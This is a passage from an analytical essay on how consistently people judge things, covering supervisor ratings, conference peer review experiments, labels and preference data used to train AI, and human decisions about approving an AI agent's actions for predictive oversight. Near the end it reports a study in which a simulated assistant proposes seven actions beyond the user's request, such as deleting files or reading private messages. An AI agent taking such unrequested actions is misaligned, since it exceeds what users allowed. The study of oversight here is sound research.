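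Newer estimates are higher. About three quarters of the people in the 1996 analysis came from a single study. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) used a method that stops large studies from dominating, and found an average of 0.65 across 132 samples. The figure was 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other employees, so the paper advises against using one average for every job. Another recent analysis also found 0.65 after keeping only studies in which both raters directly supervised the employee. In some older studies the second rater was a more senior manager, who may have seen less of the work, so the higher figure supports Murphy and DeShon's view that some of the disagreement came from raters seeing different things.

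Agreement also depends on what the ratings are for. The correlation between supervisors' ratings is about 0.61 when researchers collect them for a study and about 0.45 when the employer uses them for decisions such as pay and promotion. A supervisor who wants to motivate someone or avoid a quarrel may not give an honest rating.

### Correcting a prediction for noise

Researchers often adjust a test's correlation with job ratings to estimate what it would be if the ratings contained no noise:

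corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability.

The result depends on what counts as noise. Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Selection tests work better than we think they do* that only about 25% of the variance in ratings reflects the employee regardless of who does the rating. Applicants usually take a test before meeting their future supervisors, so the test can't predict how a particular supervisor will react to them. A test that correlates at 0.20 with ratings explains 0.20² = 4% of their variance. By this reasoning, that is 4/25 = 16% of the variance it could possibly explain.

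Sackett, Putka and Hoffman (2024), in *Same as it ever was*, reply that the 25% leaves out much of what raters agree on. It covers only what ratings from supervisors, colleagues and subordinates have in common across every aspect of the job. Two supervisors can agree that someone does their own tasks well but rarely helps others. Supervisors as a group may also see an employee differently than colleagues do. Counting everything that raters of the same kind agree on raises the predictable share to 67.7%.

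| Share of rating variance treated as predictable | Corrected correlation | Share of predictable variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no correction) | 0.20 | 4% |
| 67.7% (Sackett and colleagues) | 0.24 | 5.9% |
| 65% (2024 meta-analysis) | 0.25 | 6.2% |
| 52% (1996 meta-analysis) | 0.28 | 7.7% |
| 25% (Foster and colleagues) | 0.40 | 16% |

Sackett and colleagues have the better argument if the aim is to predict supervisors' ratings, because a test could in principle predict anything that supervisors agree on. But their own figure also depends on what they count as noise, and it falls to 52.5% if they include differences between the individual questions on the rating form.

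Correcting a test's correlation with job performance using a reliability estimate that is too low makes the test look more predictive than it is. SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, a summary for practitioners from an association of workplace psychologists, advises them to look for reliability estimates that fit their own situation instead of a general figure like 0.52. If they can't find a credible estimate, it advises leaving the correlation uncorrected.

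Foster and colleagues point out that none of these corrections makes the test better at predicting a real supervisor's rating. The test still explains 4% of the variance in those ratings. They also warn that supervisors who share a prejudice against some group will agree more closely in their ratings. The correction would then count the prejudice as part of true performance.

### Two committees, the same papers

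NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 as the conference's programme chairs, and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They divided the reviewers into two committees, which independently judged about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random. Before the results came out, Lawrence predicted that the committees would disagree on 20% of the papers and Cortes predicted 25%.

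Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger version from 2021, when the conference received 9,122 submissions. They copied a tenth of the papers and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair, who leads the discussion and recommends a decision. The people who submitted the papers knew about the experiment, but the committees did not.

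| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Decisions that differed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Papers not accepted that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

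Running the review again would therefore have replaced about half of the accepted papers, even though the committees agreed on about three quarters of all papers, mostly on rejections. If both committees had accepted papers at random at the 2021 rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. They actually disagreed on 23.0%, which is better than chance but not by a wide margin.

The 2014 result was imprecise. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would also accept somewhere between 38% and a little over 60% of accepted papers. The larger experiment gives much stronger evidence that the share is near half.

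The 2021 figures could be slightly off in either direction. They count 118 papers as agreements because the authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without these papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of cases. For 50 papers, authors commented only on the copy with better scores, which could have created disagreements. This probably had a small effect, because the conference accepted only two of those papers.

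Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers, as the cutoff model would predict. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews. In 48% of responses, they said that the paper could have gone either way and that there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they preferred the other committee's. Borderline papers don't explain all the disagreements, though, because on 24 papers each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

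Agreement was worst on rare judgments. One committee picked 29 papers to feature as talks or "spotlights" and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The two sets of reviewers flagged 42 papers between them for ethical concerns and agreed on only three.

### Where the reviewers' noise comes from

Cortes and Lawrence also split the variance of the 2014 review scores into three parts: 1.28 from the quality that all reviewers recognised in a paper, 0.24 from differences in reviewers' general severity, and 1.27 from reviewers' individual reactions to particular papers. So level noise was only about 16% of the noise, and pattern noise (including any occasion noise) was about 84%, similar to the split among the insurance underwriters.

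The model probably overstates how reliable individual reviews are. Once differences in reviewers' severity are removed, it implies that two single reviews should correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees. But the 0.55 is a correlation between average scores, and averaging cancels some of the noise. With three reviews per committee, the model implies a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75, which is much higher than 0.55.

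A likely reason is that reviewers on the same committee read each other's reviews and sometimes adjusted their scores. Huang (2026) points out in *The Review Lottery* that this makes reviewers' agreement look like evidence of the paper's quality. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) instead set the noise in their simulation to match the 0.55, a setting that implies a reliability of only 0.29 for a single review. Anyone measuring label consistency should therefore use the answers people gave before discussing them.

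The conference has grown enormously and received 30,709 submissions in 2026. The evidence doesn't clearly show that reviewing has become more arbitrary, though many researchers suspect it has. The 2014 and 2021 results were similar. Huang estimated from public scores that two committees at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. These estimates may be too low, because the same method gave 21.9% for NeurIPS 2021, where the comparable figure was 26.6%.

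### Did the reviewers choose well?

Two committees could choose the same papers and both choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence counted later citations of the papers from 2014. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

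That conclusion may be too harsh. Accepted papers mostly had high scores, so their scores fell in a narrow range, which lowers a correlation even if reviewers judge well. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. Still, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly with the citations of accepted papers (0.25) than their scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers then found easier to use.

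They also argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary. A conference that consistently misjudged one kind of paper would reject all such papers, whereas inconsistent reviewers would let some through.

### Comparing the three settings

Correlations are hard to compare with yes/no decisions, so it helps to convert them into how often two judges would agree on which of two candidates, employees or papers is better. If scores follow a bell curve, two judges whose scores have a correlation of r agree 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of the time, with the arcsine in radians. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) measured this agreement directly among reviewers at many computer science conferences, leaving out ties.

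| Judges | Correlation | Agreement on which is better |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewers on the same panel | 0.74 | 77% |
| Interviewers in separate interviews | 0.44 | 65% |
| Two supervisors | 0.52 to 0.65 | 67% to 73% |
| Two conference reviewers | not given | 61% |

Guessing would give 50%. The comparison is rough because the candidates, employees and papers may not have varied equally in quality. The figure for reviewers may also be low because the two papers in a pair could have had different reviewers, some stricter than others.

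Seeing the same evidence seems to help interviewers agree, but it doesn't ensure agreement. Conference reviewers agreed less often than supervisors, even though the reviewers all read the same paper and supervisors may see different parts of an employee's work. One possible reason is that a single score has to combine originality, clarity, significance and technical quality, which Cortes and Lawrence suggest reviewers weight differently.

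More careful reading may not remove such differences. In a survey of people who submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2021, co-authors ranked the papers they had written together. They knew these papers much better than a reviewer would, but still disagreed on which of two was better about a third of the time.

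## Labels and ratings used to train AI

Medical researchers often test whether a person gives the same answer twice. Researchers who collect labels for AI rarely do, even though they would only need to show people some of the same items again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched the main archive of research on language processing and found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers reported within-person agreement. Many of the others collected no labels, but the number is still tiny. More than half of the 56 concerned machine translation, where people rate the quality of translated text.

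Fifteen of the 56 papers gave too little information to tell how long people waited before relabelling. In most of the rest, people relabelled items in the same session, when they could easily remember their first answers. Two compared different waits, one from a few minutes to a few days and the other from a week to a month. Both found that people became less consistent as the wait grew.

### Labelling the same text twice

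Abercrombie and colleagues then ran a repeat test of their own with a two-week wait. They took 50 items from each of four existing datasets, and 16 online workers in the United States labelled all 200 items twice. Two of the tasks concerned social meaning: whether a text is offensive, and whether its sentiment is positive, negative or objective. The other two concerned language itself: whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and whether a phrase refers to something. (The "it" in "it is raining" does not.)

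| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four | 74.2% | 66.7% |

The 16 workers changed about a quarter of their labels when asked again. Even the most consistent worker repeated only 81.5% of their labels, and the least consistent repeated 67.5%, so a few careless workers can't explain the changes.

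Calculated as for the breast biopsies, occasion noise makes up about 77% of the noise here (25.8 / 33.3), and 66% to 85% in the individual tasks. So when two workers labeled an item differently, much of the disagreement probably came from answers that either worker might have changed on another day.

However, the 200 items were unusually hard. Abercrombie and colleagues chose them because the original labellers had disagreed about them, so the same workers would probably repeat more of their labels on an ordinary dataset. Some of the inconsistency may also come from inattention, a known problem with online workers.

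An earlier study, *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), got almost the same result for hate speech. People labeled texts twice over a similar period and repeated 74.5% of their labels on average. The study also varied the language between English and German, because offensive phrases tend to feel weaker in a second language. The researchers expected this to make labels less stable, but did not find that effect.

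The 2025 experiment was designed to find out why people disagree. If people give the same answer when asked again but disagree with each other, the item is probably a matter of opinion. If they also change their own answers, the item is probably ambiguous or the labelling was careless. To check this, Abercrombie and colleagues had two researchers sort items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. These categories did not predict how much the workers agreed. The two researchers also agreed little on the categories, with a kappa of 0.47 on one task and between 0.02 and 0.26 on the other three.

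The idea may still be sound, since it resembles the distinction between stable pattern noise and occasion noise. But 16 people are too few to measure a single item's within-person agreement reliably. If the true agreement is 74%, chance alone will typically move the measured figure by about 11 percentage points.

### A noise audit of common sense

People sometimes disagree even on questions that seem easy. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) asked online workers whether each of 2,000 sentences from a test of common sense, such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple", was plausible. Five workers judged each sentence. They were unanimous on 1,249 sentences, split four to one on 497, and split three to two on 254. Two workers who judged the same sentence therefore agreed about 82% of the time.

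The test's creators had published only one correct answer per sentence and had not marked which answers people might dispute. To see whether this matters when scoring an AI system, Kejriwal and colleagues gave ChatGPT 100 sentences from each group.

| Workers' votes | ChatGPT's accuracy by the workers' majority | ChatGPT's accuracy by the published answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 95% | 95% |
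| Four to one | 90% | 86% |
| Three to two | 70% | 76% |

ChatGPT seemed to do much worse on the sentences that divided people, but some of its apparent mistakes on them may be answers that two of the five workers would have accepted. Scoring it by the workers' majority instead of the published answers changed its accuracy on these sentences by four to six points. The choice would barely matter for the whole test, where weighting each group by its size gives an accuracy of 90.6% by the workers' majority and 90.4% by the published answers.

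Kejriwal and colleagues also audited a second test, in which six people answered questions about everyday situations such as camping and a visit to the dentist. They use "pattern noise" in an unusual way, to mean the spread of average answers across questions, which mostly reflects that some statements are true and others false. The audit's "residual" is what Kahneman and his co-authors call pattern noise.

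Recalculating the noise from the published figures gives results much like those for the 2,000 sentences. Two of the six people would agree 81% to 85% of the time, depending on the situation and the format. In the true/false format, level noise made up less than 5% of the noise in squared terms. In the other format, people rated how well each possible answer fitted on a four-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings to yes or no. Level noise in this format rose to about 36% for questions about bad weather, presumably because people had different ideas about what counts as a good fit. Nobody answered the same question twice in the same format, so the audit can't separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise.

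### Choosing between AI answers

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that when several people vote on which of two AI answers is better, common training methods treat a three-to-two vote the same as a unanimous one. How much harm this does depends partly on how often people disagree.

In early work on human feedback, people disagreed a lot about which AI output was better, though they agreed more often than the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) asked people to compare summaries of online posts. Hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The contractors whom Ouyang and colleagues used two years later also agreed with each other about 73% of the time.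 Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found only about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its online workers. Anthropic had mostly let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmless, which may partly explain the lower figure.

Newer figures for the same kind of question are not obviously better. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had two of 33 graduate students judge each of 720 comparisons from Anthropic. The students could also say they had no preference. The two students gave the same answer 59% of the time and had opposite preferences 19% of the time. In the rest, only one had a preference. Chance agreement with three possible answers is about 36%, so 59% is roughly equivalent to 68% agreement when students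 must choose one of two options.

People agree much more when they have to identify something specific than when they have to choose the better answer, because choosing requires each person to decide how much accuracy, tone and caution should count. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had three people label 120 software tools by what the tools could do, such as deleting files or sending messages, and by whether they handled sensitive data. Agreement was high (0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha for the first question and 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa for the second), although Yan had deliberately included ambiguous tools. Raters who looked for particular kinds of undesirable behaviour in EUDAIMONIA also mostly agreed.

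### Items, people or the form of the question

Dsouza and Kovatchev wanted to know whether disagreement comes mainly from the items, the people or the form of the question. At a different time, they had the same students rate each AI answer separately from 1 to 5, in a reshuffled order. They then used the two ratings to work out which answer each student preferred.

| Comparison | Same preference |
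|---|---|
| Two students, choosing between answers | 59% |
| Two students, rating answers separately | 54% |
| One student, choosing and rating | 60% |

The first two rows give little evidence that direct choices are more reliable than separate ratings, and kappa was nearly the same for both formats (0.40 and 0.38). Developers usually collect direct choices because they believe that format is more reliable.

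More surprisingly, the third row shows that changing the form of a question altered a student's answer about as often as giving the question to a different student. But students answered the two formats at different times, and none answered the same question twice in the same format. Some answers would probably have changed even if the format had not, as they did when workers in Abercrombie and colleagues' study relabelled items with identical instructions.

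Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the form of the question than on the item. Students disagreed widely on about 10% of the answers they rated separately and 13% of the pairs they compared, but the two sets of difficult items overlapped by only about 25%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because with only two students per item, the pair will often agree by luck even on a hard one. Suppose that 46% of items are hard, and that in either format two students have a 25% chance of disagreeing widely about a hard item and no chance of doing so about any other. About 11.5% of items would then cause wide disagreement in each format, and only a quarter of those would also do so in the other, even though the format made no difference. The study does show that a preference someone expresses in one format is a poor guide to what they will say in another, but it doesn't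 show that the format is the cause.

### Two ratings from one person

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people talked to AI models and rated the answers. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. Neither dataset was designed to test whether people give the same rating twice, so the researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings were at least 15 points apart.

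| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by one person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median person's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Both totals include many pairs in which a careful person might well have given two different ratings. In PRISM, all but one of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical AI answers. In the other 71, the person rated two different answers, and one may have been better.

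The problem is worse in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. Even after lowering their threshold for similarity, Ghafouri and colleagues found only seven pairs of similar prompts. Most of the dataset's 100 raters had judged each pair. The researchers expected people to rate the two prompts differently in four of the pairs. In one of these, both prompts are requests for a story about children tormenting a cat, but the second also specifies injuries and a slow decline. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results came from people who rated the worse prompt as clearly more harmful, as the researchers had expected.

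The median for PRISM is also hard to interpret because it suggests that a typical person was inconsistent on more than half of their pairs, although only a fifth of all pairs were. Both figures can be right if a few people contributed many consistent pairs, but then neither describes the whole group well.

Exact repeats provide better evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person's ratings of the same answer, to the same prompt and from the same model, differed by 15 to 90 points. They sorted these cases by what they thought had gone wrong.

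| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (no real opinion) | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" received 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference (formed while answering) | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact (confusion or inattention) | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words received 47 and 1 |
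| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement received 63 and 85 |

The person who rated the greeting probably didn't have a settled view of it that changed twice. But the 44 cases can't show how common such behaviour is, because the researchers looked only at repeats with large differences. Some 65 pairs of identical answers received inconsistent ratings, out of at most 683 pairs, so the rate for identical answers is at least 9.5%. It could be much higher, depending on how many identical answers people rated consistently.

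The explanations also follow partly from how Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases. They called a case a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a reason to hold a stable preference about the content, and then reported that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes. They acknowledge that the sorting required interpretation and that they could not observe what people were thinking. A person who gives a greeting 10 points may be misusing the scale or protesting that the reply was dull. PRISM also showed people answers side by side, so the same greeting could look worse next to a warmer one.

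### Different words for the same request

In each of the three remaining pairs in PluriHarms, the two requests were meant to be the same but worded differently. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to increase the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

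Most of the large differences came from two of the three pairs. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points for 24.2% of people on the reactor requests and 22.2% on two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, but for only 5% on two harmless questions about executives at the bank Goldman Sachs.

It's debatable whether those two pairs were equivalent. One of the questions about the app specified that the researcher would not exploit the weaknesses, while the other asked for detailed steps without that assurance. The reactor requests are closer in meaning, but people rated the first almost 15 points higher on average. A predictor could learn a shared reaction like that, unlike random variation. Three pairs are too few to estimate how often wording affects harm ratings, but they show that it can affect them a great deal.

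### When inconsistent raters are removed

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing inconsistent raters to clean up the data would therefore also raise the average harm score.

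The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments. But the scale could also produce some of this pattern. A person who rates every dangerous request 100 will never have two ratings 15 points apart, while a person who usually rates such requests about 60 has room to vary in both directions. Severe raters may look consistent because their ratings are near the top of the scale, even if they think no more carefully than anyone else.

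Some of the 18.6% would have flipped even if the researchers had removed raters at random. If three of five raters call a prompt harmful, removing two of those three reverses the verdict. To judge how much inconsistency matters, we would need to compare this result with the result of removing the same number of raters at random.

Even so, the result is a reason to be careful about filtering labels. Ghafouri and colleagues found that personal characteristics, such as age group or politics, explained little of the inconsistency, so developers can't easily use them to screen out inconsistent raters in advance. They acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering would improve a reward model. If the consistent raters are just more severe, filtering would change the standard the reward model learns without making the model more accurate.

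### Experts reviewing AI work

Experts, like online workers, disagree about open-ended work. The experts in GDPval agreed with each other about as often (71%) as OpenAI's early contractors did. The experts were judging much harder material, so expertise may still make a difference.

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a test of AI answers to health questions, gives its graders a more specific task. Physicians wrote criteria for a good answer, such as whether it tells the user to seek emergency care, and several physicians then judged whether the same answers met some of these criteria. OpenAI scored each physician by how well their judgments matched those of the others, and scored an AI grader in the same way. The AI grader did better than the average physician in five of the test's seven areas. This was possible only because the physicians often disagreed, since each would have had a perfect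 score if they had always agreed.

AI models do less well at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experts considered better. Across 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In a rerun Sarah Wang published in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

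With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. The best result, 60%, was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below 50% would not mean that a model preferred bad proposals. Experts' disagreement limits how well anyone can match their labels, but if other people can score 77%, disagreement can't be the main reason that the models did so badly.

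### Approving an agent's actions

The judgments closest to those in predictive oversight are decisions about whether an AI agent may do something. Yan, whose tool labels showed high agreement, also ran an experiment on these decisions, in which 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Its tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

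People in the first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model allowed routine actions and referred the rest, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. People in the third group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask each time, or never do it. The table shows how often people approved each excessive action when the assistant asked.

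| Action | Decided on everything | AI screened first | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
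| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People often disagreed even when they saw the same requests in the same way. In the first group, two participants chosen at random would have given the same answer to one of these requests about 59% of the time. Not every approval was a mistake, since someone might welcome a call to the airport that they hadn't thought to ask for. But for the other six actions, the answers would have given a predictor of "the human answer" little consistent signal to learn from.

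Yan warns against concluding that setting rules made people more willing to approve actions, because people in the third group saw a request only if their own rule was to ask. Those who had chosen "never" for a kind of action weren't asked about it, and they would probably have refused more often. But this selection doesn't explain the whole gap. If we count actions the rules blocked as refusals and actions they allowed as approvals, the third group still let through 60% of the excessive actions.

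Yan at first assigned people to groups at random, but later recruited extra participants for the third group alone. The difference in how many excessive actions went through was at least as large among the original participants, although only 16 of them were in the third group. So the design with rules probably led to weaker protection in this simulation. The experiment can't show whether people approved more because they had written rules, because they saw fewer requests, or for some other reason.

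Yan also compared these decisions with participants' answers to general questions asked before the simulated day began, such as whether an assistant should buy an optional extra they hadn't asked for. In the third group, 56 requests matched an earlier answer of "never", and people approved 24 of them.

A $12 insurance policy is more specific than "an optional extra" and may seem more reasonable, so this is not a repeat test. The 56 requests also exclude people who said "never" and then made it a rule, who were probably the most consistent. Still, 17 of the 35 people in the group approved at least one action of a kind they had earlier said they would never allow. A predictor that had learned their general views perfectly would have refused all 24 requests that they later approved.

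## Which human answer should be predicted

When people's answers vary, no predictor can match all of them, so its designer must choose which answer it should predict, and there are at least six candidates.

Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete a folder of old contracts, and the company could ask any of five reviewers. Reviewers J, K and L each have a 60% chance of approving on any given day, and M and N each have a 10% chance. If the reviewers had a whole day to investigate, four of the five would approve, because the backup log lists a second copy of every file. But the log is wrong, and the deletion would destroy the only copy of one contract.

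| Target | Best prediction | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| J's next answer | 60% chance of "yes" | Ask J once |
| J's usual answer | "Yes" | Ask J many times |
| The majority of the group's usual answers | "Yes" | Ask all five many times |
| The full distribution of answers | 40% "yes", 60% "no" | Ask many reviewers on many days |
| The answer after long reflection | "Yes", from four of the five | Give the reviewers a day each |
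| The true answer | "No" | Look for the missing copy |

Three of the five reviewers (J, K and L) usually approve the deletion but sometimes refuse, while M and N are firmly against it. A reviewer picked at random would therefore refuse 60% of the time. If all five voted independently on the same day, a majority would approve the deletion only 30% of the time. A designer who aims for "the majority answer" has to specify whether this means the result of one real vote or the answer most reviewers usually give.

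In Christiano's counterfactual loop, the target is the next answer from whoever would be asked. This is the easiest to check, because every real review provides one such answer. But the company presumably cares more about keeping its contracts than about what J will say on Tuesday. It would have lost a contract here even with a perfect prediction of its reviewers' most careful judgment.

### Yes or no, or a probability

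J's usual answer, the majority of usual answers and the true answer are each either "yes" or "no", so a single verdict can be correct, though a predictor that is unsure can still give a probability. A predictor should output a probability for J's next answer, which isn't settled in advance, and for the distribution, which isn't a yes/no answer.

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, people should approve 40% of the cases where it forecasts a 40% chance of approval. But calibration alone isn't enough. If people approve 90% of one kind of request and 10% of another, equally common kind, a predictor that always forecasts 50% is calibrated but doesn't distinguish between the two.

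A proper scoring rule rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. One example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. If the real chance of "yes" is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The predictor can reduce only (q − p)², which is zero when the forecast q equals the real chance p. The other term, p(1 − p), comes from the variation in the answers. For a random review of the contracts, where p is 0.4, forecasting 40% gives an expected score of 0.24, while forecasting 0% gives 0.40. In the example with two kinds of request, always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, and forecasting 90% and 10% scores 0.09.

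Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, a confident "no" would have an average penalty of 0.40 and an honest 40% would have one of 0.48, so the predictor would learn to exaggerate. Counting matches has a similar flaw, because a predictor that is 51% sure of "yes" gets the same credit as one that is 99% sure.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, warns against measuring calibration with majority labels when people disagree. Suppose 60% of people say "yes" to each of 100 questions. A forecast of 60% describes them perfectly, but the majority label is "yes" every time, so a predictor that gives this forecast would look badly underconfident. Plank recommends also comparing the model's output with the whole distribution of human answers, for example using cross-entropy, which is based on the logarithm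 of the probability the model gave each answer.

Predicting probabilities would also help with Yudkowsky's example of the rare but important remark, because a forecast that gives the remark a 1% chance each time still includes it as a possibility.

A good forecast doesn't settle what to do, because the agent must either delete the folder or leave it, with no option in between. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, make this point about online moderation, where a site must either remove a comment or leave it up. They wanted to know how many people would agree with the decision.

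### Scoring a verdict against each person

Gordon and colleagues compare a classifier's prediction with each person's primary label, which is the label that person would give most often if they labelled the same item attentively many times with no memory of earlier attempts. Hardly any dataset contains enough repeated labels to observe this directly, so Gordon and colleagues estimate it in four steps.

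1. Estimate how often people depart from their usual answer. If someone departs from it with probability f each time, two of their answers will differ with probability r = 2f(1 − f). Repeated labels give r, and solving for f gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.
2. Work out the spread of usual answers. If a share u of people usually say "toxic", the share who say so on a given occasion is s = u(1 − f) + (1 − u)f. So u = (s − f) / (1 − 2f).
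3. Draw about ten simulated people for each item from that spread.
4. Compare the classifier's single verdict with each simulated person's usual answer.

Their main example uses 1.8 million online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, with about 100,000 repeated labels. On comments that roughly 55% to 60% of people called toxic, people changed 29.1% of their answers when they labelled the same comment again, which makes f 17.6%. If 60% of people call such a comment toxic, the formula removes the occasional departures and estimates that 65% usually would.

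This correction assumes that people on both sides depart from their usual answer equally often, but the five contract reviewers don't. They would change 36% of their answers on average, so f would be 23.5% and the formula would estimate that 31% of them usually approve, when 60% do. Gordon and colleagues recognise that uneven rates could stop the method from reducing noise, and they tested it on 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times. The method closed 27% of the gap between a classifier's measured accuracy and the figure based on people's most frequent answers.

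They then scored an imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority label. They used ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic item above a random non-toxic one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier scored 1 against majority labels but only 0.73 against individual people's usual answers.

A simplified example with similar numbers shows why. Suppose ten people judge each of 100 comments. On 10 comments, eight of the ten people usually say "toxic". On another 80, one person does, and on the last 10, nobody does. The majority verdict is "toxic" for only the first 10 comments.

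- People give 160 "toxic" answers in total, and the majority verdict matches 80 of them, or 50%.
- They give 840 "not toxic" answers, and it matches 820 of them, or 97.6%.
- For a classifier that only says yes or no, ROC AUC is the average of these two percentages, which is 0.74.

The perfect classifier misses half of the "toxic" answers because they come from people who are outvoted on their comment. Yet it agrees with 900 of the 1,000 answers. The published figures for the real comments also imply about 90% agreement, so people would reject only about a tenth of its verdicts, even though its ROC AUC falls from 1 to 0.73. ROC AUC falls further because it gives the rare "toxic" answers as much weight as all the others together. That may be appropriate if the people who find a comment toxic are the ones it could hurt.

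In the simplified example, a predictor that output the share of people who find each comment toxic would score 0.77, above the 0.73 that Gordon and colleagues describe as the best any classifier could achieve. It would score higher because it could rank the comments that bother one person above those that bother nobody. The 0.73 figure also depends on the estimate of f. It is 0.70 if every label counts as a usual answer, and 0.81 if f is estimated from statistical patterns in the labels instead of from repeats.

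A real model scored 0.97 against majority labels and 0.73 against individuals' labels, almost the same as the perfect classifier. Disagreement mattered much less on some other tasks. Always giving the majority verdict matched 99.7% of people's usual answers about which meaning of a word a sentence uses, compared with 62.6% of their usual answers about whether an article is credible.

### Dividing by people's own consistency

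Some researchers adjust for inconsistency by dividing a model's accuracy by how often people repeat their own answers. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and answered survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart.

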